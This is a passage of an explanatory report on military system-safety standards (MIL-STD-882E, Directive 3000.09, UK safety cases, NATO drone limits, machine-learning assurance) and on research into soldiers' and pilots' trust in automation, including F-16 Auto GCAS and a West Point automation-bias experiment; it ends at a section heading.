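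A programme can also skip the analysis, but software at index 1 then counts as a high risk, and the programme manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. According to a presentation published by the NDIA, the US defence industry association, a programme that completes the tasks uses the results to reassess the original hazard. But the tasks produce findings about the software, not a failure rate, so somebody still has to judge what they imply about the chance of a death.

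### A standard from 2012

The current version of MIL-STD-882E is Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists as active. The change carried out part of a Pentagon plan to reduce harm to civilians. The services have been discussing a separate, general revision since 2021.

A joint working group must recommend whether to revise MIL-STD-882E, replace parts of it or cancel it in favour of a non-government standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in a Pentagon briefing, *MIL-STD-882E*, that technical experts had found 62 gaps and that the group had not yet decided. If the Pentagon keeps the standard, the Air Force will write a new version, 882F, in stages and then start on 882G.

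The software rules therefore date from the year in which neural networks first clearly beat other methods at recognising objects in photographs. The code that runs a neural network is short and readable, but the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples. An analyst could check every line of the robot's code and still have little idea whether the robot would recognise a soldier crouching behind a crate.

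### Precepts and review boards

The US Department of Defense has added guidance for uncrewed systems in its *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). The guide contains 36 precepts: nine for managing a programme, 12 for operating the system and 15 for designing it. It replaced a 2007 edition, which included a precept that a system should switch to a predetermined, expected state if it unexpectedly loses its command link.

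The guide covers dangers that the older standard barely touches, including machines that keep learning and machines that cause unintended harm to complete a mission. For example, a robot that had to deliver ammunition as fast as possible might drive through a crowd. The guide also distinguishes a "command entity", always a person with authority over the system, from a "control entity", which can be software. Somebody must be able to withdraw the software's authority at any time.

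These precepts are advisory, but a programme that departs from one should record the engineering reason and get approval from the official who accepts the resulting risk. The Pentagon's engineers also acknowledge that testing and safety analysis methods will have to improve as systems become more autonomous, so following the guide does not by itself make up for the limits of current methods.

Weapon safety review boards provide an outside check on weapon programmes. The US Navy set up its board after a rocket fired accidentally on the carrier USS Forrestal in 1967, starting a fire that killed 134 people. A programme presents its hazard analyses to specialists who don't work for it, and a separate panel examines the software. The Army and Air Force have their own boards, and the services review shared weapons jointly.

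Such boards have traditionally dealt with explosives, fuzes and unintended launches, so they are well suited to hazards like a gun that fires without a command. A robot that works as designed but fires at the wrong person is a different problem, which US policy covers mainly in Directive 3000.09.

### Directive 3000.09 in late 2026

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through realistic testing and rigorous hardware and software verification. Testers need evidence that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will stop or prompt an operator for instructions if it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. After a software change, they must repeat enough tests to show that the safety features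 still work.

Senior officials must also review fully autonomous weapons twice, before formal development begins and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the current version of the policy added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but did not impose major new limits on development.

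The Department of Defense directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. If the ammunition robot had no gun, it would be outside the directive, even though it could still run someone over. If it had a gun that fired only at targets an operator had selected, it would be classed as semi-autonomous, even if it drove itself, and could avoid the senior reviews.

Weapons can also be hard to classify. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator selected those targets. Some weapons could already operate with full autonomy and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, so a change in how troops use them could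 put them in a category that needs senior review.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an official description of "appropriate" as a flexible term. Flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both missile defence, which allows only seconds to decide, and a drone that can watch a road all day. But it also leaves testers without a fixed standard.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in September, but there was no public sign of a new version as of early December, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. The memorandum calls for reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI, and for standard methods of testing it. It also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That could mean removing duplicate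 forms or removing a safety review, depending on who decides what is necessary.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's requirement for human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would do the same for some of the directive's testing rules and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. These reports would be especially useful if they included wrong target choices that did no damage, which accident records leave out. A separate provision, summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, would require the defence secretary to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver under the directive, including the reason and expected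 duration.

The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to approve some weapons faster. In October 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a directive that aims to shorten the historically slow process for buying and fielding weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). He reissued it with corrections in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The Pentagon could cut duplicate paperwork without harm, but cutting safety analysis would be risky because a counter-drone crew, like the Patriot crews in Iraq, may have very little time to tell a friendly aircraft from an enemy one.

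### Britain: making the case for safety

British military equipment needs a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Defence Standard 00-56 sets out what contractors must provide. It gives them more freedom than a fixed list of analyses would, but they must explain why their evidence is enough.

The main claim in a safety case for the robot might be that the robot is acceptably safe when carrying supplies inside a base at walking pace in dry weather. Smaller claims would support this, for instance that the scanner stops the robot in time and that no single electrical fault can fire the gun. Each needs evidence, such as the 300 staged trials. The main claim covers only the stated conditions, so the safety case would not justify sending the robot into a town in the rain.

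Britain also has a test for when to stop adding safety measures. Risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so the owner has to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The idea comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Even a risk that meets this test can be too high to tolerate. The civilian safety regulator's usual upper limits are a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

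With the speed limit but no scanners, the fleet of 200 robots would be expected to kill ten people. If scanners cost £20,000 each, fitting the whole fleet would cost £4 million and prevent almost ten deaths, at about £400,000 per death prevented. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so under the test the army would have to buy the scanners. A second set at the same price could prevent at most the remaining 0.1 deaths, at a cost of at least £40 million per death prevented. That is about 20 times the official value, so the army could reasonably decline to buy it.

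Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, the first scanner matters because it changes the risk from high to serious. A measure that halved the number of deaths but left the hazard in the same cell of the matrix would not change the rating. The US standard does require engineers to reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level within cost, schedule and performance, but the official again decides what is acceptable. ALARP, however, works best when engineers can estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent, which is hardest for the decision-making software.

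The UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI systems from planning to disposal and requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for their use. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", while the American one is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Oversight could mean watching a machine that acts by itself, whereas judgement suggests that a person makes the important choice. Both standards depend heavily on what counts as appropriate. JSP 936 adds to the existing safety rules, so a military robot would still need a safety case.

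### NATO's numerical targets

NATO's airworthiness standards for uncrewed aircraft set actual limits. For fixed-wing drones weighing up to 150 kilograms, STANAG 4703 limits the combined chance of all catastrophic failures per flight hour. "Catastrophic" here mainly means an uncontrolled flight or crash that could kill someone. Up to 15 kilograms the limit is 1 in 10,000. Above that it depends on weight:

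maximum rate of catastrophic failures per flight hour = 0.0015 ÷ maximum takeoff weight in kilograms

A drone that weighs twice as much as another is allowed half as many catastrophic failures per flight hour, because it will do more damage when it hits the ground. A 50-kilogram drone is allowed one catastrophic failure in about 33,000 flight hours, and a 150-kilogram drone one in 100,000.

STANAG 4671, which covers larger fixed-wing drones, limits each type of catastrophic failure to one per million flight hours. Ten types, each just within the limit, would together produce one failure per 100,000 hours, the total allowed for a 150-kilogram drone. Unlike the US matrix, these rules require engineers to consider how hazards add up.

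The Reaper's record of 1.61 aircraft destroyed per 100,000 hours, slightly worse than NATO's limit, covers different events. It includes losses from crew errors and controlled ditchings at sea. NATO's limit covers only technical failures that leave the aircraft out of control, so a drone can meet it even if it bombs the wrong building.

The Royal Air Force's Protector shows that a large drone can pass this kind of examination. General Atomics developed it from the Reaper and designed it to meet STANAG 4671. In 2025, more than eight years after the prototype's first flight, Britain's Military Aviation Authority gave the Protector a type certificate, which allows it to fly over populated areas. The RAF had operated its Reapers only abroad.

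Regulators based the Protector's certificate on design analysis, component data and tests, because the 16 aircraft that Britain ordered would take far too long to fly enough hours to measure an accident rate. For critical software, airworthiness engineers use a method similar to the one in MIL-STD-882E and demand more rigorous development and checking where a failure would be worse. The Protector takes off and lands automatically, but a crew flies its missions and decides when to fire, so its certificate is not a precedent for software that makes those decisions.

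### Machine learning inside a safety case

Engineers at the University of York developed a way of building this kind of argument for software that learns from data. They call it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and published it in 2021. It has six stages, shown here for the ammunition robot:

| Stage | What the team would do for the robot |
|---|---|
| Scope | Decide what the person detector must do for the whole robot to be safe |
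| Requirements | Turn this into measurable targets, such as detecting 99.9 per cent of people within 15 metres |
| Data | Collect images that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, including people who are crouching or partly hidden |
| Learning | Train the network and record why the team chose this design |
| Verification | Test it on images that the developers did not use for training |
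| Deployment | Check that it still works on the robot's own cameras and computer, and monitor it in use |

Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. If verification shows that the detector misses soldiers in white winter clothing, the team collects more images of them. The results also feed into the robot's overall safety case. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 may be good enough there if the scanner can catch most of its errors.

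Even with AMLAS, the central difficulty is knowing whether the data cover everything the robot will meet. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like, and an enemy may try to look like something else. But AMLAS requires the team to write down the conditions it has considered, so a reviewer can notice, for example, that there are no images of casualties on stretchers.

Borg and colleagues tried out the whole method on SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They took the rare step of publishing the complete safety case and the software, so other engineers could challenge the argument. A second network detects images unlike those in the training data, because the pedestrian detector is less reliable on them. They concluded that SMIRK was safe, but only within a narrow set of conditions in a simulator. SMIRK is the closest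 civilian equivalent to the robot's person detector, but engineers would still have to redo the whole safety argument before using it on real roads, let alone in war.

### Do the standards assume predictable software?

Critics often say the standards assume that software does the same thing every time and that engineers can specify in advance what it should do. Defenders reply that MIL-STD-882E never requires a predicted failure rate for software, and that its categories work for any kind of program. A learned detector gets the highest criticality index if its errors could kill, just as conventional code would. The standard also lets engineers put a simple safety device around a complex program, as with the scanner.

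This defence is only partly convincing. The rigour tasks increase confidence that software performs as specified. That helps when the specification is good, but the Patriot that shot down the British Tornado was correctly applying criteria that were too broad. A careful analysis of the requirements might have found that error. For a neural network, much of the specification is in the training data, which MIL-STD-882E's mandatory tasks don't mention. AMLAS and similar methods can fill the gap, but the mandatory US text doesn't require programme managers to use them.

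The opposite complaint is that the standard leaves too much open. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that the standard gives little detail on which measures or analyses suit each level of risk, and recommends borrowing from a safety standard for cars. More detail would help inexperienced teams, but it would go out of date faster, and the Pentagon has already spent years deciding what to do with the current text.

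### Paperwork and the loss of a Nimrod

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The ministry and its contractors had completed the Nimrod's safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that they had done it badly because they assumed an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified.

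Fuel could leak near a very hot pipe, and a competent safety case should have identified this danger without any new mathematics. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended keeping safety cases, but wanted them to be shorter, understandable to operators, and written by people who knew the aircraft. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage anyone from assuming from the start that the aircraft was safe.

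Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Defenders of safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe, can reply that an independent reviewer should do that, and that a written argument is easier to challenge than a vague assurance. Both sides lack good data, because hardly anyone has compared accident rates with and without safety cases.

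A hazard log can fail in the same way, because recording a hazard doesn't make anyone pay to remove it. The Osprey's managers identified its hazards but left many unresolved for years. Their log later helped auditors count the open risks. An unfinished safety case for a new drone would at least be a warning to the official who signs for it, provided that official reads more than the summary.

### Hazards between systems

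Safety engineers traditionally look for parts that can fail. But parts that pass their tests individually can still be dangerous in combination, as with the Patriot radars that created ghost tracks over Iraq.

MIL-STD-882E covers hazards that arise when systems interact. It requires engineers to examine interfaces and to reassess old software when they connect it to new systems. It also describes a full analysis of hazards across a "system of systems", but this task is optional, and a contractor performs it only if the contract names it. Even then, a single contractor may not know enough to do it. For example, the maker of an ammunition robot can't easily find out how another company's drone will behave when both use the same radio channel.

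Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts with commands instead of broken parts. Engineers ask how each command could cause harm even if all the equipment works. The robot's command to stop could be dangerous in four ways:

- The software doesn't give it when a person is ahead.
- The software gives it in the wrong place, and a truck following the robot hits it.
- It comes too late.
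- It ends too soon, and the robot moves off before the person is clear.

A search for component failures could easily miss the truck accident, because the robot would have stopped as designed. STPA still depends on the team knowing which other vehicles will be there, and it finds hazards without estimating how likely they are. It works best as an addition to the matrix, because the team needs a list of hazards before it can use the matrix to rate them.

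### Fewer people to check the tests

All these standards depend on somebody independent to question the evidence. Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether the services tested weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. In his memorandum, he described some of its work as redundant and estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

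The services run their own tests, so they can keep testing despite the cut. The office approves test plans for major programmes and tells Congress whether the tests were adequate. With half the staff, it must either cover fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. Some of its work may well have duplicated what the services do, but a service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to make its own tests less demanding. Auditors from outside the Navy reported that the Aegis tests were unrealistic.

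The 2026 White House memorandum calls for a new test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. A range would let the services stage more situations that seldom arise in ordinary flying or driving, but they would still need testers who understand machine learning and are free to report bad results. Cheap drones may get the least scrutiny, since small purchases often fall outside the test office's oversight.

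## What experiments and surveys show about trust in military automation

Engineers write safety cases for the officials who accept the risk. The pilots and soldiers who use the equipment seldom read them, and they decide for themselves how far to rely on it. They can rely on it too much or too little, which psychologists call misuse and disuse. *Trust in automation*, a widely cited review by Lee and See, describes a case of misuse on the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an example of disuse, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

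### Trust, reliance and how researchers measure them

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, which trust makes more likely but doesn't determine. A gunner may trust a tracking computer but have no time to switch it on, and an overworked drone operator may leave the autopilot running despite doubting it.

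Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. If one drone fails on 1 mission in 10 and another on 1 in 1,000, an operator who trusts both about equally has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine or the right moment. An operator might have good reason to trust a drone's landing system but not its target recognition.

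The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, but *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* points out that questionnaires can't follow trust continuously during a task and that the way researchers present them can bias the answers. Researchers can also test whether people take a machine's advice, or count how often operators override it or switch it off. These two methods measure reliance directly, but an operator who never intervenes may have had nothing to correct or may have stopped watching. None of the three methods shows whether trust is well calibrated unless the researchers also know how often the machine was right.

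Most of these trust measures come from laboratories. According to *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024), the number of ways to measure trust has grown rapidly, but researchers have given little thought to how well the measures work in real operations.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The best evidence from real operations concerns software that takes control of an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. According to Air Force Magazine, such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Their share of aircraft losses is less clear. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) puts it at roughly half and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* at 26 per cent, though both cite Air Force data.

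Engineers had already fitted the F-16 with six warning systems, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. The systems also often warned too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored them or switched them off.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works without any response from the pilot. Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software scans the map ahead of the aircraft and keeps calculating the path that an emergency climb would follow. If that path is about to touch the ground, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system or turn it off.

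The difficult decision was when the system should take control. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains how the engineers set the timing. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The engineers expressed the limit as time to impact, whereas earlier systems had used height. Pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from the ground, according to Air Force Magazine, and the system waits until they have only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left to react. A pilot who has not pulled up by then is unlikely to see the takeover as interference.

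The designers' first goal was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid collisions. This order can prevent more crashes if it keeps pilots from switching the system off. A system that would prevent every crash but is switched off for a fifth of the dangerous flying prevents only 80 per cent of crashes, fewer than one that stays on and prevents 98 per cent.

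By autumn 2010 the laboratory had completed 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was about 1 in 560 recoveries under the conditions tested. The Air Force began installing the software on F-16s in September 2014 and had equipped more than 600 by 2016.

Auto GCAS saved its first pilot in November 2014, during a steep strafing attack, and a second over the Mediterranean less than two months later. The best-known case is a student from an allied country who blacked out while training in Arizona. The jet dived from about 17,000 feet, and the system began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep. The student later met some of the people who had tested the software (Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*).

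AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest save in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin reports 12 and 13. The three counts probably come from successive versions of the same list.

Every count of a save assumes that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This is usually a reliable assumption because the system acts so late, and it is very reliable for the unconscious student. It is a little weaker for conscious pilots. The first pilot saved, for example, also pulled back on the stick and recovered much higher than the software would have alone.

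The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it is not a measured success rate. Measuring the success rate would require counting the F-16s that hit the ground with the system switched on.

### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots met the system with "fierce resistance" even though it could save their lives, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of Air Force slides from 2017. The slides also give a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed 11 people as an example of reluctance to use automation.

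Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about Auto GCAS. The pilots cared most about false alarms, and they became much more accepting of the system once they had seen that it avoided them. They also valued its high reliability in tests and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move together as the aircraft nears the point where the software takes over, which let the pilots anticipate what it would do.

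Test pilots know far more about a new system than other pilots do. From 2015 to 2018, researchers therefore surveyed and interviewed pilots in ordinary F-16 units. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, reported on the first year's interviews, and Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised all three years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
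|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Had experienced an activation | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and were often confused by it. Early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it turned off. Technical information about why an error had happened helped. If pilots learn that an unexpected pull-up came from, say, a fault in the terrain map, they know when to expect another, which they wouldn't if they heard only that a jet had pulled up by itself.

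The saves did more than anything else to change pilots' opinions. By the second year, stories about them had spread among pilots, and the video of the unconscious student was the tipping point. Instructors had also begun telling pilots to practise a manually triggered version of the recovery, which made the manoeuvre familiar. Trust rose even though pilots were increasingly worried about a new kind of nuisance activation, for which a correction was on its way by the third year.

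Testers had completed the 1,670 successful recoveries more than four years before the first survey, yet pilots' trust was still moderate at best. The testers' good reputation helped, but it took rescues of real pilots to make trust universal. About two-thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced an activation, so their trust came largely from other people's accounts and from practice.

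A dramatic video is generally a risky basis for trust, because it shows that a system can work but not how often it fails. In this case the video agreed with the test record, so pilots persuaded by it ended up with roughly the right opinion. But an equally dramatic video of a drone hitting a difficult target could persuade soldiers to trust the drone whether it succeeds nine times in ten or one time in ten.

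The study can't separate the effects of the saves, the training and the software corrections, because all of them happened in the same units over the same years. It also had no comparison group without the system. The number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half, and those who disliked the system may have been less willing to answer again. But their absence is unlikely to explain a change as large as this one, from widespread doubt to near-universal trust, especially as the interviews showed the same change.

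Most of this is evidence of too little trust, but Lyons and colleagues also worried about too much. A pilot who believes the software will always step in might fly more aggressively, using the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can fly. By the third year, units had incorporated the chevrons into training for strafing attacks. That may be sensible, but it is close to the use the researchers had warned about. It would take flight data from before and after the system arrived to see whether pilots now pull up later.

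Resistance to automatic ground-collision avoidance has since given way to demand. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan wrote to the head of the US Air Force asking for faster work on its version of the system, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). The US Navy is about to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler carrier jets, according to Aviation Week. Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

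Auto GCAS is unusually easy for pilots to trust because it does one thing, acts for a few seconds and protects the pilots themselves. A drone that flies alongside a pilot for hours and chooses its own route gives the pilot many more chances to doubt it, and its successes are harder to recognise.

There is less evidence about machines of that kind. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports on research into whether fighter pilots show the pull-down effect, in which one unreliable drone lowers their trust in the others. Experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, which is what Lee and See mean by specificity. Wang (2025) examined more than 200 hours of test flights with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot, and traced how trust rose and fell with conditions, even when the autonomy was working normally.

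### Nine countries and West Point

Laboratory studies can test for automation bias more directly, because researchers decide when the machine is wrong. In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. (The Chinese and Russian samples covered only city residents.) Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and published the results in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

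Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

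In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested. Automation bias also depended on experience with AI. People with almost no experience slightly distrusted it, those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the questions on AI knowledge correctly, so very few experts can have taken part.

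For a fair comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 members of the public who were no older than 25 and had attended university:

| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
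| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Average trust in AI, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and experience with it.

Cadets and members of the public had nearly the same average trust score, and individual scores did not predict who would follow bad advice. A survey of attitudes would therefore not have shown the main difference between the groups.

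Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. Experience with AI did not predict the errors, which is evidence against the role of AI education. A simpler explanation is that many participants from the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard. They scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing has no reason to stick to a first answer. Adjusting for practice scores removes only part of this problem, because five rounds give only a rough measure of effort and skill. The two groups also differed in nationality and answered three years apart.

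There is a further question about what well-calibrated trust would have looked like. Suppose a participant is right with probability p and the advice is right, independently, with probability q. When they disagree:

chance that the advice is right = q(1 − p) ÷ [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

The advice was right about half the time, so q was 0.5 and the formula reduces to 1 − p. If cadets did as well as they had when practising, the advice was right in only 23 per cent of disagreements, and they were wise to ignore it. For the public the figure was 48 per cent, so switching barely reduced their accuracy. But nobody told the participants that the advice was no better than chance. A cadet who reasonably assumed that an extensively tested AI was right 90 per cent of the time should have put the chance that it was right in a disagreement at 73 per cent, and switched. The experiment shows that cadets were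 harder to mislead than the public, but not that they would follow a good system when they should.

It is still unclear how often officers reject correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues read their figures for rejected correct advice as evidence that distrust is much more common than automation bias, and equally common in both groups. But the number of rounds counted equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the calculation apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected its advice. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice, so this could describe most of the cases counted as rejections.

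The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. The other form is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Classifying pictures for course credit is very different from combat, where a mistake can kill someone, as it did when a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado.

### Does evidence of testing make a difference?

Few studies have varied safety evidence directly, and the West Point experiment is one of them. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. It made hardly any difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Among the young public, the description of the testing had no clear effect. (These percentages are about half of what the paper's summary tables imply, so the ratio between them is more dependable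 than the levels.)

The result suggests that future officers consider testing when they decide whether to rely on a system. But the evidence of testing the cadets saw was a single sentence, which gave no error rate and did not describe the tests. The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so cadets who gave its advice more weight were misled, even though they were responding sensibly to what they knew. A real operator who relies on a manufacturer's assurance could be misled in the same way.

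A better experiment would give operators different test records, such as 3 failures in 1,000 trials or 3 in 30, make the machine fail at the recorded rate, and measure whether operators' reliance matched the record. It would also include records from the wrong conditions, such as daylight tests of a drone about to fly at night, to see whether operators noticed the mismatch.

Good performance can also encourage excessive reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. But a more accurate machine can still result in fewer errors overall, even if its operator catches none of them. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and its operator never notices, one error gets through. If it is wrong 100 times and the operator catches half, 50 get through.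 The danger arises when the accurate machine is used in conditions where it is no longer accurate and its operator has stopped checking.

### What soldiers and the public say

Surveys of soldiers mostly measure attitudes. Paul Lushenko has studied both cadets and serving members of the US military. Some of this work used conjoint experiments, in which people judge invented systems with randomly varied features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. According to Kahn and colleagues, his research found that some military respondents trust AI in theory but are conservative about how the military should use and oversee it.

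The West Point survey found a similar mixture of enthusiasm and caution. Kahn and colleagues report net agreement, the percentage who agree minus the percentage who disagree:

| Statement about AI | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| It has many beneficial applications | +72.5 | +87.7 |
| It is exciting | +61.6 | +79.5 |
| It is sinister | +6.9 | −32.8 |
| Its dangers are worrying | +16.2 | +36.2 |
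| It is more accurate than humans | +26.6 | −6.9 |

Cadets were keener on AI than the public was but much less likely to believe that it outperforms people. These differences offset each other when the answers were combined into a single trust score, so the two groups had almost the same average. The questions were also about AI in general, and a soldier could reasonably like a translation program but distrust an armed robot.

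In an Ipsos poll of 26 countries in December 2018, 61 per cent of adults opposed the use of autonomous weapons, and two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Better test results would not answer that objection. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, uses a distinction drawn by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust, which is trust that a system is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which is trust that it is sincere and ethical. A weapon that reliably finds and hits vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians could earn performance trust but not moral trust. Wood adds that peacekeepers might distrust a lethal drone that a unit fighting a regular army would trust, because their missions differ.

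But opposition depends on circumstances. In two survey experiments published in 2016, Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect US troops, and more supportive of developing them if other countries were doing so. Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues looked at safety more directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), an experiment with a large sample of Americans. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed that autonomous weapons were more prone to error than weapons under human control, but there was only limited evidence that concerns about human dignity affected them. People who give pollsters a moral reason for their answer may therefore have other reasons too. However, the participants in these experiments were judging hypothetical weapons, without having seen test reports or accidents.

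## Whether safety assurance must come before trust

People who say an autonomous weapon must be proven safe before anyone trusts it may mean three things. They may mean that soldiers won't trust it without safety assurance, a psychological claim. They may mean that soldiers shouldn't trust it without that assurance, because they would have no good reason to. Or they may mean that armed forces shouldn't field it without that assurance, a policy claim. None of these claims implies the others. Soldiers can trust a weapon for bad reasons, and a commander can sensibly field, within tight limits, a weapon that nobody fully trusts.

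### Whether soldiers will trust it anyway

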